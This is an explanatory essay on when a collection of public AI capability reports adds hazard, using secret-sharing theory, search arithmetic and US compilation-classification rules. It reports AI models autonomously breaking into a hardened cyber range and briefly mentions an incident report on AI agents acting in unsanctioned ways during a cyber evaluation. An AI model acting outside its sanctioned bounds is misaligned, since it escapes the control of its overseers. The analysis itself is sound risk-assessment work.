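# When a collection of individually harmless AI capability reports becomes a hazard

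## What are AI capability reports, and why collect them?

An AI capability report is a document that gives evidence of what an AI system can do in a dangerous field, such as breaking into computer networks or working with pathogens. AI companies write them about their own models, and government institutes, specialist testing firms and academics write others. Some of the evidence comes from accounts of real incidents. The writers usually cut the most sensitive details and then judge the rest safe to publish.

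AI capability reports are spread across many websites and formats. A security team that wants to know how fast AI hacking ability is growing has to find them, read them and work out which results are comparable. The obvious remedy is a repository, which is a maintained collection of capability reports, or of data taken from them, that people can search in one place. Its keeper, the person or body that runs it, decides what goes in and who may see it. Even if each document was safe to publish, whether the repository is safe depends partly on what the documents contain.

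### One report as an example

On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published results from Zero Energy, its hardest "cyber range". A cyber range is a simulated computer network for practising attack and defence, and this one imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), it has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, an earlier AISI range, and its builders did not deliberately leave a way in.

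Three OpenAI models attempted AISI's hardened cyber range without human help. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) gives a median for GPT-6.2 Astra of 15.4 hours, $168 and 73.1 million tokens (the pieces of text used to measure a model's work). GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours and $429.

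AISI listed many caveats. The testers had switched off the models' safeguards, so the results do not describe what the public could get from the same models. The network was small, had no real users and used no cloud services, which most organisations now rely on. No human or AI defenders were watching it and responding. A configuration error also gave the models a better starting position than the testers had intended. These caveats make the result look less alarming. But as Zorz notes, AISI also said that better supporting software, a bigger budget or a human steering the model could each improve the result. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

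A reader of the published summary learns fairly precisely what these two models could do, under what conditions, and at what cost. Nobody could break into a network with these figures. AISI added that the results support OpenAI's view that both models have crossed its "Critical" threshold for cyber capability.

### Other kinds of report

Developers publish their own counterpart to AISI's evaluation, the system card, alongside a new model. It describes the model's training, behaviour and safety tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out two weeks before the AISI report and has separate chapters on biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and the model's ability to improve AI systems. Some cards also include outside findings. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes evaluations by AISI and Apollo Research, an independent evaluator.

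A risk report covers a company's models together and appears on a schedule. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, issues one every three to six months, and the August 2026 edition ran to 186 pages, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). A reader often needs both the risk report and the system card. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic names the hacking tests on which Mythos 5.1 beat an earlier model. It also raises its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", and refers readers to the risk report for the discussion.

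Private evaluators often work with the developer before release. The security firm Irregular did so with GPT-6 Astra, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges in one suite, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The older Sol made no progress on Zero Energy, so a model can score zero in one report and respectably in another.

Academic benchmarks are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Any developer can run them, but developers sometimes alter them first. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI changed ProtocolQA, a test from the research group FutureHouse, from multiple choice to open-ended questions to make it harder and more realistic. Scores from the two versions aren't comparable, so it is a mistake to copy them into one column under the name "ProtocolQA".

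Incident accounts are the least structured kind of report. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, had warned of an increase in AI-assisted attacks across several sectors since September. The agency added that the attackers were exploiting no new weaknesses. Such an account has no score and no count of failed attempts, so it provides little evidence of what a model can do at its best. But it describes real attackers, which a laboratory test cannot. AISI's publications also include an incident report on AI agents that behaved in unsanctioned ways during a routine cyber evaluation.

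### The fields that make a score readable

McCaslin and colleagues drew up STREAM, a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capability, because many model reports left out basic details. Under its 28 criteria, a report should give, among other details, the exact model version, the number and type of test items, the scoring method, the number of runs and a human score for comparison. It should also state which safeguards were active and how the testers tried to get the model's best performance. Cyber reports such as AISI's also include time and cost.

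Two of these fields can completely change what a score means, and one of them is the tools the model was given. The consultancy Booz Allen ranked 18 models on breaking into a live network, and only Claude Mythos finished the task. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the gap closed when a cheap "harness" was added, meaning software that wraps around a model, gives it tools and organises its steps. A reader who saw only the ranking would have concluded that only one model was worth worrying about.

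Test results also depend on which safeguards a model has. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio describes testing several variants of GPT-6.2 Astra before release in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). An early variant without the outer layer of filters rarely refused the requests in one misuse test. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated variant that refused all of them. The variants with full production safeguards had also refused every request. A hasty collector might leave out which safeguards were present, and the entry for "GPT-6.2 Astra" could then list a refusal rate near zero or of 100 percent, either of which would be accurate for some variant.

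### Four things a collector can build

The simplest collection is a list of links, such as OpenAI's Deployment Safety Hub, where the company gathers its system cards on a single site. Such a list would give only the title and date of the Zero Energy report. It saves readers some searching, but they still have to do all the reading, which is considerable. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) welcomed the new information in Anthropic's August report but noted that it also meant another 186 pages to read every so often.

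A table of extracted data takes the fields out of the documents and lines them up. The research group Epoch AI does this for benchmark scores on its public benchmarking hub. A small table for two of AISI's cyber ranges would look like this:

| Report | Model | Range | Planted way in? | Runs solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | Yes | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | No | None |
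| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | No | 11 of 11 completed |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | No | 12 of 12 |

The first row comes from AISI's April evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, on a weakly defended network that the institute thought would take a human about 20 hours. The table quickly shows that a great deal changed in eight months, but readers can easily miss that the two ranges are different tests, and the table omits the configuration error. Extracting results makes them quick to compare but removes most of what a careful reader would want to know before comparing them.

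In an expert synthesis, people who understand the tests decide which results belong together and what they show, including trends that a single test of a single model can't reveal. AISI's Frontier AI Trends Report, first published in December 2025, draws on the institute's research on more than 30 advanced systems. AISI has also pooled cyber results to estimate how fast the length of tasks that models can complete is growing, measured by how long human experts would take. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI put the doubling time at 8 months in November 2025 and at 4.7 months by February 2026. Another AISI comparison found that openly downloadable models had narrowed their lag behind the best closed models, which had been 6 to 10 months in its 2025 tests.

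A live database is updated as new events occur. The AI Incident Database, a long-running public example, collects press reports of harm involving AI and groups those about the same event. Policy trackers do something similar for company documents. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic — Claude Sonnet 5 System Card* (2026) describes a revision, logged on 14 July 2026, that altered 251 sentences, many only in spacing or punctuation. It rates the change as low in severity and offers to alert subscribers to the next one. A live database would add rows to the Zero Energy entry as AISI tests other companies' models, which AISI expects to do.

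These forms overlap, and a large repository may contain all of them. They differ considerably in how much work the keeper has done for the reader, which affects how dangerous a collection could be.

### Who uses them

The main users are defenders, meaning the security teams, biosecurity workers, safety researchers, regulators and journalists who use capability evidence to reduce harm. Security agencies may be the clearest case. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warned that progress in AI models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations" and urged them to reassess their resilience in light of the Zero Energy results. Inside government, *When AI Leaves the Lab*, a British case study on using advanced models to protect public bodies, cites AISI's evaluations as evidence of what the models can now do.

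Policymakers need to see how AI capabilities change over time. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025), the British government's announcement of the Trends Report, presented the report as a way to see how quickly the technology is improving and noted that the evidence came from controlled tests. McCaslin and colleagues argue that researchers and companies can use detailed results to forecast dangerous capabilities and prepare safeguards and defensive tools in time. Forecasting depends heavily on comparing results across models and dates, so it is the use most hindered when those results are scattered across many publications.

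Demand for shared collections is growing. The Singapore Consensus, a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, lists shared reporting of serious AI-enabled cyber incidents among its priorities (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026).

### The question, stated exactly

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. The information can be specific data, such as the blueprint for a bomb, or a general idea whose details a capable reader could work out alone. Bostrom uses the term "attention hazard" for the added risk of drawing attention to an especially potent idea or piece of data, even when it is already in the open literature.

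He argues that because there are countless ways to do harm, an adversary who wants the most effective one faces "a vast search task", and anyone who narrows the options does part of that task for them. So the better defenders concentrate on their worst vulnerabilities, the more useful their conclusions become to an attacker. A repository that sorts capability reports by severity, as its users would surely want, narrows the search in a similar way.

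So the repository could be hazardous even if everything in it is already public. Bostrom's paper doesn't establish that it is, because he catalogues the ways information can harm but expressly leaves aside how common or serious those harms are and how they compare with the benefits. He also warns that clumsy suppression often backfires, because an adversary who notices the concealment may infer that the hidden information is valuable.

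What needs measuring is a difference. Take a set of capability reports that are all public, and write R(reports) for the risk from adversaries when the reports are scattered across the web. Write R(reports + repository) for the risk when the same reports are still out there and somebody has also collected them. The danger that the collection adds is

R(reports + repository) − R(reports).

If the Zero Energy summary by itself prompts a criminal to try a particular model, that harm appears in both terms and cancels out, so it may count against publishing the summary but not against the repository. The difference contains only what the criminal gains from finding the summary beside the others, already sorted and compared. Governments have long made a similar claim in court. Their "mosaic argument" is that harmless pieces of information deserve protection because an adversary could combine them.

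The size of the difference depends on how much time, skill and money an adversary would need to build the same collection unaided. A list of links takes a few days to build with a search engine, so an adversary who can spare the time gains very little from the keeper's version. An expert synthesis is much harder to reproduce, because someone has to know which results to believe.

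## How can a collection reveal more than its items?

Let h(i) be the harm that follows from releasing one capability report, i, by itself, and let H(S) be the harm from releasing a whole set of reports, S, as a collection. The collection is hazardous in itself when

H(S) > Σ h(i),

meaning that the harm from the set is greater than the harms from its members added together. If each of 50 reports makes some crime very slightly more likely, their collection will probably do so too, but it meets this condition only if its effect is larger than 50 slight effects.

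The excess can come from two places. Let U(S) be the harm when all the reports are public and nobody has gathered them. Then

H(S) − Σ h(i) = [H(S) − U(S)] + [U(S) − Σ h(i)].

The first bracket is the difference in risk defined at the end of the previous section, which is what the keeper adds by collecting the reports. The second bracket is there because some facts combine, and anyone who reads all the reports can put them together without the keeper's help. So if the people to worry about had already read everything in a repository, it can satisfy the inequality even though its keeper has added no danger.

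The hazard of a collection, H(S), need not equal the sum of its items' hazards, and cryptographers have built sets of items for which it doesn't. *Classification of Compilations of Information*, a chapter of a reference work on US government secrecy, argues about unclassified documents that zeros sum to zero. Applied to harmless reports, for which each h(i) is zero, that argument shows that the sum is zero but not that H(S) is.

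### Pieces that are useless apart

In *How to Share a Secret*, Shamir (1979) describes eleven scientists who want to lock up their documents so that the cabinet opens only when at least six of them are present. With ordinary padlocks, they would need 462 locks, and each scientist would carry 252 keys. Shamir instead turns the secret into a number and divides it into pieces. Any k pieces are enough to recover the number, but k − 1 pieces leave every possible value equally likely.

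When k is 2, the method needs only a straight line. If the secret is 4 and the randomly chosen slope is 3, the line is y = 4 + 3x, and one person might get the point (1, 7) and another (2, 10). Shamir does the arithmetic modulo a prime number, here 11, so the numbers wrap round like hours on a clock. For each possible secret from 0 to 10, exactly one slope gives a line through (1, 7), so the person holding only that point can't rule out any secret. Two people who combine their points can work out the line and find the secret where it meets the vertical axis, at 4.

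The usual measure of what somebody learns is mutual information. I(T; X) is the number of bits by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about T, where one bit is the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question. Take a secret T that is a single yes or no. Let X₁ be a coin flip, and let X₂ be the same as T if the coin lands heads and the opposite of T if it lands tails. Then

I(T; X₁) = 0, I(T; X₂) = 0, and I(T; X₁, X₂) = 1 bit.

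If a thief could profit from T, releasing either share alone would do no harm and releasing both would do all of it.

*Secret Sharing and Shared Information* (Rauh, 2017) gives the general rule. In a perfect secret-sharing scheme, an authorised group can recover the whole secret, and any other group knows no more about it than someone who holds no shares. Such schemes exist for any choice of authorised groups, as long as adding a member never removes a group's authority. A keeper who checks reports only two at a time could therefore miss a dangerous combination, because in a three-part scheme every pair can reveal 0 bits about the secret while all three parts together reveal it completely.

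Secret sharing proves that the inequality can hold when every h(i) is zero, but it doesn't make this likely for capability reports. Shamir designed the pieces to look like random numbers. Readers can learn a good deal from a single system card, and nobody wrote it to be meaningful only when combined with another document.

### Synergy and redundancy

Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, divide what two sources reveal about a target into four parts. Each source may have some unique information, which the other lacks. They may share some information (redundancy), and they may reveal some only in combination (synergy). One source alone supplies its unique part plus the redundant part, while both together supply all four parts, with the redundant part counted once. Subtracting gives

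I(T; X₁, X₂) − I(T; X₁) − I(T; X₂) = synergy − redundancy.

Two sources provide more information together than the sum of what each provides alone only when their synergy is larger than their redundancy. *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (Liardi, Down and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the extremes with two letters. If one letter is encrypted and the other explains how to decrypt it, neither conveys the message alone, so all the information is synergistic. If both contain the same plain message, the second letter adds nothing and all the information is redundant.

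Most pairs of items both combine and overlap. In a version of an example from Williams and Beer, a parcel is equally likely to be in room A, B or C. You can learn from one note whether it is in A, and from another whether it is in B. Each note gives about 0.9 bits of information, for a sum of 1.8. The notes combine, since only a reader of both can be sure that the parcel is in C. But they overlap by more than they combine, so reading both gives only 1.6 bits, which is enough to locate the parcel.

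We can't yet calculate these quantities for a real repository because the theory isn't ready. Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 rival ways of separating synergy from redundancy, with no consensus on which is best. These methods can give the same difference between synergy and redundancy, because ordinary mutual information fixes it, but different values for each. The number of terms also grows quickly, from four with two sources to 18 with three, 166 with four and 7,579 with five. Rauh also found that a natural extension of the secret-sharing idea forces some terms to be negative, and a negative amount of information is hard to interpret.

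Harm can also grow faster than information. Suppose four harmless-looking documents each contain one digit of a four-digit padlock code, and the lock jams after three wrong tries. The digits are independent, so their information adds up without synergy. A thief with no digits has a 3 in 10,000 chance of opening the lock, and knowing one digit raises that to 3 in 1,000. Four such improvements sum to about 1 percentage point. Knowing all four digits raises the chance to 100 percent, an improvement roughly 90 times as large as that sum.

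### Joining tables and seeing trends

The rest of this section follows a hypothetical cheat who wants to use AI to win small cash prizes in newspaper crossword competitions. The capability reports in this example are published tests of how well different models solve crosswords.

One test report scores "build 7.3" at 92 percent without naming the product. A software company's release notes mention that build 7.3 runs its free phone app. Neither document alone is much use to the cheat, but a table that joins them on the build number shows that a free app can solve a hard crossword.

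Sometimes a reader can work out an unpublished result by subtraction. Suppose a company announces that its ten models average 61 percent, and a separate table lists nine of them, which average 58. Ten times 61 is 610 and nine times 58 is 522, so the missing model, perhaps one the company hasn't released, scored 88. *Inference Control*, a textbook chapter on how databases leak information, gives a similar example with salaries. A university laboratory had only one female professor, so asking for the average salary of all professors and the average for the men would have revealed hers.

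Medicine has a well-known real case. Patients with Raynaud's disease, a circulation disorder, tend to have thick blood and platelets that clump together. Fish oil contains a substance that reduces both. In 1986, Don Swanson compared the titles of articles on the two subjects and joined them into a new hypothesis, as *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow* recounts. Swanson was a mathematician and information scientist rather than a physician, according to *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining*, and later turned to other separated literatures, including one on viruses as weapons. He called what lies between such literatures "undiscovered public knowledge". *The Creation of New Knowledge by Information Retrieval and Classification* argues that even when all the facts are in print, nobody draws the inference until somebody retrieves them together, which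 matters for a repository. If that is right, the first bracket in the equation above can be large, because many combinations go unnoticed for years.

Secrecy officials call this mechanism "association". A 2005 newsletter from the US Department of Energy distinguishes associations, in which a few facts (usually two) reveal something sensitive when linked, from compilations, in which many items gain value from their selection, arrangement or completeness. *Classification of Associations of Information* gives the example of an ordinary part shipped to a defence contractor that makes only one secret product. The part is sold openly, but its delivery to that contractor reveals that the product uses it.

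Someone can also join records from two different collections. *Inference Control* describes a British system that sold figures on doctors' prescribing after disguising who the doctors were. By 2015 a competitor was selling similar figures, disguised differently, and a drug company that bought both could occasionally work out what some doctors had prescribed. So a keeper who has checked their own repository thoroughly may still have to consider what other repositories contain.

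Putting reports in order reveals trends. If crossword scores in four successive months are 20, 24, 29 and 35 percent, no single figure would interest a cheat. Together they show growth of about a fifth each month. If that continued, the models would pass 80 percent five months later, so the cheat now knows roughly when to enter. *Inference Control* mentions a New Zealand journalist who used lists of military and diplomatic personnel to identify many officers of that country's signals intelligence service. The journalist recognized them by the pattern of their postings over time, which no single list would have shown.

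Weak evidence accumulates in a similar way. Suppose five independent tests each double the odds that an app can beat human finalists. A reader who starts at even odds would reach 2 to 1 after seeing one test and 32 to 1 after seeing all five, because the factors multiply. If the tests share a flaw, the combined evidence is weaker, closer to that of one test repeated five times.

### Saving a search

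A collection can help even if it reveals nothing new. Suppose the cheat needs ten tips, scattered over ten websites, and finds each with probability 0.8. If the finds are independent, the chance of getting all ten is

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11.

On average the cheat finds eight tips and is stuck. A complete collection raises the chance from 0.11 to 1.

This easily satisfies the harm inequality. Giving the cheat one of the ten tips raises the chance of a full set by 0.027, to 0.8⁹, or about 0.134. Ten such gains sum to 0.27, but giving the cheat the whole collection raises the chance by 0.89. Every tip was already public, so all of that gain comes from collecting them.

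The calculation assumes that finding one tip doesn't change the chance of finding another, which is rarely true. Tips often sit on the same website, and some people are simply better at searching. Other assumptions matter too:

| Assumption | Chance of success without the collection |
|---|---|
| Ten independent finds at 0.8 each | 0.11 |
| Half of searchers find each tip with probability 0.95, half with 0.65 | 0.31 |
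| The cheat makes a second, independent search for each missing tip | 0.66 |
| Any eight of the ten tips are enough | 0.68 |
| Whoever finds one tip finds them all | 0.80 |

In the last row, the collection raises the chance of success only from 0.80 to 1. The second row is perhaps the most realistic, and its average combines two very different groups. Good searchers succeed 60 percent of the time unaided and poor ones about 1 percent, so the collection mostly helps the poor searchers. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, reach a similar conclusion about biological information. If the likely adversaries are few and sophisticated, they probably know the easily found facts already, so sharing those facts adds little risk. But if there are many unsophisticated adversaries, publicising even an easily found fact can be risky, because some of them would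 never have found it.

Some pieces are also harder to find than others. Lewis and colleagues argue that the hardest piece is the most hazardous, and that any one piece is less hazardous when many others are still missing. If nine tips in the example instead each have a 0.8 probability of being found and the tenth only 0.01, the chance of finding all ten unaided falls to about 0.0013. Collecting the nine easy tips raises it to 0.01, while publishing only the hard one raises it to 0.13. A repository that leaves out the hardest piece can therefore be long, convenient and fairly safe.

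The calculation doesn't include the effect of knowing that the list is complete. A cheat with eight tips may not know that two are missing. If the keeper vouches that the list is complete, the cheat also knows when to stop looking.

Someone who has all the information may still be unable to use it. Lewis and colleagues note that even with perfect knowledge, only large, state-like organisations could build nuclear weapons. Where money, equipment or hands-on skill is the obstacle, raising the chance of a full set from 0.11 to 1 may hardly change the harm.

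### Sorting good claims from bad

Searchers also find too much. Suppose the cheat has to make ten choices, such as which app to use and how to phrase a clue, and the web offers two contradictory answers to each. There are

2¹⁰ = 1,024

combinations, and only one works. Trying them one after another would take about 512 attempts on average, which is nearly ten years at one competition a week. If an expert marks the right answer to each choice, one combination remains.

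This number assumes that the cheat can't tell good answers from bad, and that the only feedback is whether the whole combination worked. Someone who picks the right answer nine times out of ten would succeed on the first attempt with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. If the cheat can test each choice separately at home, at most ten tests will settle all the choices, and the expert's sorting saves only an afternoon. Sorting is therefore most dangerous where trials are slow, expensive or likely to attract attention.

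The expert also has to be right. An expert who gets each of the ten choices right 95 percent of the time produces a fully correct list only about 60 percent of the time, and a cheat who trusts a wrong list may do worse than one who keeps experimenting. But a partial list can still be useful, because settling five of the ten choices cuts the number of combinations left to try from 1,024 to 32.

Bad information on the web therefore gives some protection, which careful curation removes. Someone curating capability reports would have to settle questions that defenders also want answered, such as which score to believe when two laboratories disagree and whether a weak result reflects the model or a badly run test.

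### Ranking and open gaps

A ranking can help someone misuse a collection of reports even if it contains no new fact. Suppose an AI could easily win three of 40 crossword competitions, and a cheat has time to enter three. Choosing at random, the cheat would include at least one of the easy ones about 21 percent of the time. Choosing from the top of a list sorted by how easily AI wins, the cheat would be certain to include one. Bostrom calls this an attention hazard, and it can arise without an explicit ranking. In Bostrom's example, a public debate that concentrates on defence against viral attacks may suggest to an adversary that viruses are more promising than conventional explosives or chemicals.

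Lewis and colleagues give two historical cases. Japan began its biological weapons programme after other powers renounced such weapons in the Geneva protocols, which suggested that those powers thought the weapons useful. American concern about bioterrorism later prompted Al-Qaeda to start its own programme. These cases support the idea that attention matters, but neither adversary was reading a ranked list, so they don't show how much such a list would add to public alarm.

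A list of unfixed weaknesses is more directly useful to a cheat. Suppose a table records which of the 40 competitions have started checking for AI-written entries. One organiser's admission that it has no check yet does little harm, but the full column shows the cheat which competitions to target and which to avoid.

Gaps can combine as well as accumulate. *NCSC Technical Report*, a 1990s guide to database security by Ashby, Jajodia and colleagues from the US National Computer Security Center, gives the example of a communications network. An attacker gains little from learning that one or two circuits have failed, but someone who knows about every failure may notice that all the traffic now depends on a single link. This is synergy in the sense used above, because the weak point is a property of the whole pattern of failures and doesn't appear in any single outage notice.

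This works only if the outages are simultaneous, which limits the danger. For secret sharing, Shamir suggests issuing new pieces often, because a thief can't combine pieces from different editions. An attacker may likewise be unable to combine old and new capability reports if the developer has changed its safeguards in between. A repository of every safeguard's current state is therefore more useful to an attacker than an archive of past states.

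### What a clerk could supply, and what needs an expert

*Classification of Compilations of Information* distinguishes collections that a clerk could make from those that need an expert. A clerk can draw a map of land ownership from public records, or put a list of residents into alphabetical order. Only an expert can choose the reliable data for a chemistry handbook, or write a review article that assesses the accuracy of other people's results. Applied to the mechanisms above, the distinction looks like this:

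| Mechanism | Who could supply it | When it adds little |
|---|---|---|
| Joining on a shared field | A clerk, once somebody has thought of the field | Most readers already know both tables |
| Revealing a trend | A clerk if the tests are identical, otherwise an expert | The tests are too few or too old |
| Saving search | A clerk | The items sit on one or two familiar sites |
| Sorting claims | An expert | Each claim is cheap to test separately |
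| Ranking | A clerk for one published score, an expert for overall severity | The top option is already notorious |
| Showing open gaps | A clerk if organisations publish their status, otherwise an expert | Organisations fix the gaps quickly |

Purely clerical work can make a collection dangerous, even if the chapter is right, in a sense, to treat only the expert's contribution as new information. In the search example, such work raises an adversary's chance of success from 0.11 to 1. The distinction between clerk and expert is a better guide to how long the danger lasts than to whether it exists, because an adversary can reproduce a clerk's work much sooner than an expert's, particularly now that AI search tools can do much of the clerical work.

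In many collections, redundancy will outweigh every other effect. If the cheat can learn about the same free app from any of three articles, one article does as much harm as all three together, and H(S) is about a third of Σ h(i). News reports on the Zero Energy test, for example, repeat AISI's main result, and each adds a few figures of its own, such as the fastest run or the median cost. Someone who reads them all learns only slightly more than someone who reads one. Repositories of capability reports are likely to contain a lot of redundant material, because developers, evaluators and journalists often describe the same tests.

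Size alone is therefore a poor sign of danger. Ashby and colleagues discuss a traditional example, an intelligence agency's telephone book, which is classified as a whole even though each entry is unclassified. They ask whether the agency wants to protect, for example, the total number of staff, the size of one department or the names of a few specialists, since each would require removing different entries. They also report that some researchers consider rules based on the number of items fundamentally unsound. With a similar list, of army units, it is hard to get anyone to decide how many units can appear together before the list becomes sensitive.

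## When may a government classify a collection of unclassified items?

US officials had to decide whether to let a file of individually harmless papers circulate together or classify the whole file as Secret long before anyone tested an AI model. The current rule depends on whether the papers together reveal something new, not on how many there are.

### The current rule

Under section 1.7(e) of Executive Order 13526, *Classified National Security Information* (Obama, 2009), US officials may classify a compilation of unclassified items if it "reveals an additional association or relationship". That relationship must itself qualify for classification, and the individual items must not already reveal it.

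The relationship can be classified only if it passes the same tests as any other secret. The US government must own, produce or control the information. It must belong to one of eight categories, such as military plans, or the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems that matter to national security. An authorised official must expect disclosure to damage national security and be able to describe the damage. If there is significant doubt, the official must leave the information unclassified.

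This rule covers only some of the ways a collection can be hazardous. Joining two tables can reveal a relationship, and so can ordering results by date. But officials can't classify a collection merely because it would save an adversary a month of searching, since that reveals nothing new.

The condition about individual items presumably means that no single item reveals the relationship. Almost no compilation would qualify if the condition meant that nobody could work out the relationship from all the items together, because that is usually how the compiler found it. The order therefore lets officials classify a conclusion that an outsider with the same papers could reach. Most disagreement about compilations is over whether this makes sense.

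NASA's version, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Compilation* (2013), repeats the test and defines a compilation as an aggregate of "pre-existing unclassified items of information". Unclassified items aren't necessarily public. A maintenance log can be unclassified and never leave the building, so an adversary may struggle to get it. Capability reports that companies have posted online are already public, so a government would gain less by classifying a collection of them.

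The order's implementing directive, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Classified National Security Information* (2010), lets any official who handles a combination of items apply existing guidance that already covers it. If the combination reveals something new, the official must refer it to an "original classification authority", a person with the power to classify information for the first time. That person needn't write down the expected damage when making the decision, but must be able to do so if somebody challenges it.

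Each unclassified paragraph in a classified compilation keeps its own mark, (U), while the document as a whole carries a label such as Secret. The compiler must also state clearly when the portions together are classified and when they aren't. In an imaginary example from a National Archives marking booklet, four paragraphs give the weight, height, length and cost of "widget A". According to a note at the bottom, the weight combined with the height is Secret, and every other combination is unclassified. Staff can therefore share the length and the cost together, or the weight alone.

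The note is marked (U), for unclassified, although it identifies exactly which two facts matter. That may do little harm inside a Secret document, but if the maintainer of a public repository explained which two columns not to combine, that would be an attention hazard.

The booklet also mentions a 2017 notice that extended the idea to items already classified at a lower level. In its example, a mission's nature and location are each Confidential (the lowest level), but a document containing both is Secret.

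The order was still in force in late 2026. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which supervises the classification system, treated it as binding when it told agencies in March how to handle classified information in AI systems (ISOO, 2026). In August, the office's director wrote in *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (ISOO, 2026) that the order defines the rules for classification. ISOO's list of notices included new classification guidance from September and did not mark the 2017 notice on compilations as cancelled.

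### Quist's objection

Arvin Quist, a classification officer at the Department of Energy's Oak Ridge site in Tennessee, argued in June 1991 that officials should not classify mere compilations. *Classification of Compilations of Information* proposes that a compilation is unclassified if every component, including the context, is unclassified and the compiler has added no substantive information.

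The main argument against classifying a compilation of unclassified items is that an adversary can make one without spying. When officials leave an item unclassified, they have decided that they needn't keep it from an adversary. Classifying the government's own compilation therefore costs money and protects nothing. It also harms the credibility of the classification system, because staff who see officials guarding what anyone can assemble may take real secrets less seriously.

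Quist supports this with what classification officers call the keystone principle. In the Department of Energy's wording, officials must not subdivide classified nuclear information so that "all its components (including contextual information) are unclassified". If a secret photograph were cut into puzzle pieces, for example, at least one important piece would have to stay secret, or anyone could rebuild the picture. So if officials have followed the principle and every component is unclassified, the whole must be unclassified too.

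The principle is an instruction to officials and doesn't describe how information behaves. Shamir's method, after all, divides a secret into pieces that reveal nothing separately. The keystone principle can still cope with such a case, but at a price. If there are n pieces and any k of them reveal the secret, officials have to protect

n − k + 1

pieces, so that only k − 1 remain in circulation. In Shamir's example of eleven scientists, any six of whom can open the cabinet, that means protecting six pieces that are useless individually.

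Quist accepts this consequence. Defense Department officials had sometimes classified lists of project titles because the lists showed trends in secret research, even though each title was unclassified. Quist replies that if the trends deserve protection, the officials should have classified the titles. When a compilation appears to reveal a secret, whoever cleared the individual items probably made a mistake, because they should have assumed that readers would be highly qualified and would know all the related unclassified information.

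That is a lot to ask of someone clearing a single document, and it works best where one authority clears everything before release. No one does this for AI capability reports. OpenAI, Anthropic, AISI and the academic groups each decide for themselves what to release, and none of them can withhold a piece that another has already published. If their reports combine into something dangerous, a keeper applying the keystone principle may correctly identify the mistake but have no way to correct it.

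### The sum of zeros

Quist also offers an argument from arithmetic. Suppose that releasing one Confidential item does 1 unit of damage. An unclassified item does none, by definition, so releasing a thousand of them does

1,000 × 0 = 0

units of damage, and the compilation should be unclassified.

This assumes that harm adds, and secret sharing shows that it need not. But the argument can fail even when harm does simply add, because "unclassified" doesn't really mean zero. Officials leave an item unclassified when they expect too little damage to justify protecting it. If they start classifying at 1 unit, they will leave out an item that does 0.02 units, and 50 different items of that kind do

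50 × 0.02 = 1

unit of damage together. Some of Quist's zeros may therefore be small numbers rounded down. The present order probably adds to the rounding, since officials must leave doubtful items unclassified.

Quist recognises that the total damage from a set of items isn't always the sum of the damage each would do alone. To discuss whether many Confidential items could together deserve the label Secret, Quist gives a Secret item 100 units of damage and a Confidential item one, so 100 Confidential items would match a Secret one. But the items have to be different, because a list of 100 access codes for the same computer does little more harm than one code. That correction can only lower the total, and Quist doesn't make the opposite correction for items that do more damage together than they would separately.

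Quist considers this rule for Confidential items sound in theory but unworkable. An employee cleared only for Confidential material might read one report with 60 items and another with 50, and would then have Secret information without breaking any rule.

In a footnote to the sum-of-zeros argument, Quist admits that it may fail if officials balance risks against benefits, because the risks of several items may be independent while their benefits overlap. Suppose that ten reports each carry a risk of 2 and a benefit of 5. Each is worth releasing on its own. But if defenders learn the same lesson from all ten, the set has a total risk of 20 and a benefit of only 5.

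The concession counts more against the people who publish capability reports than against someone who keeps a collection of them, because the keeper starts work after the publishers have taken the ten risks. The same reasoning can also support publication. If defenders need all ten reports to see a trend, the set is worth more to them than the ten separate benefits combined, and judging the reports one at a time would undervalue publication.

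### Associations and mere compilations

Quist's rule bans classifying a compilation only when it contains no association, meaning a link between facts that reveals a secret. Quist agrees that officials may classify such a link. Section 1.7(e) of the 2009 order likewise applies only where there is an additional association or relationship. Under both, a convenient list with nothing new in it should stay unclassified.

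When a link between the items does exist, the order lets officials classify the collection and leave every item unclassified, but Quist would have them classify at least one item, because otherwise an adversary could make the link too. Quist's approach is better when an adversary can easily get the items. When the items sit in government files that are hard to search or reach, classifying only the collection may give real protection, and it lets staff keep using the items separately.

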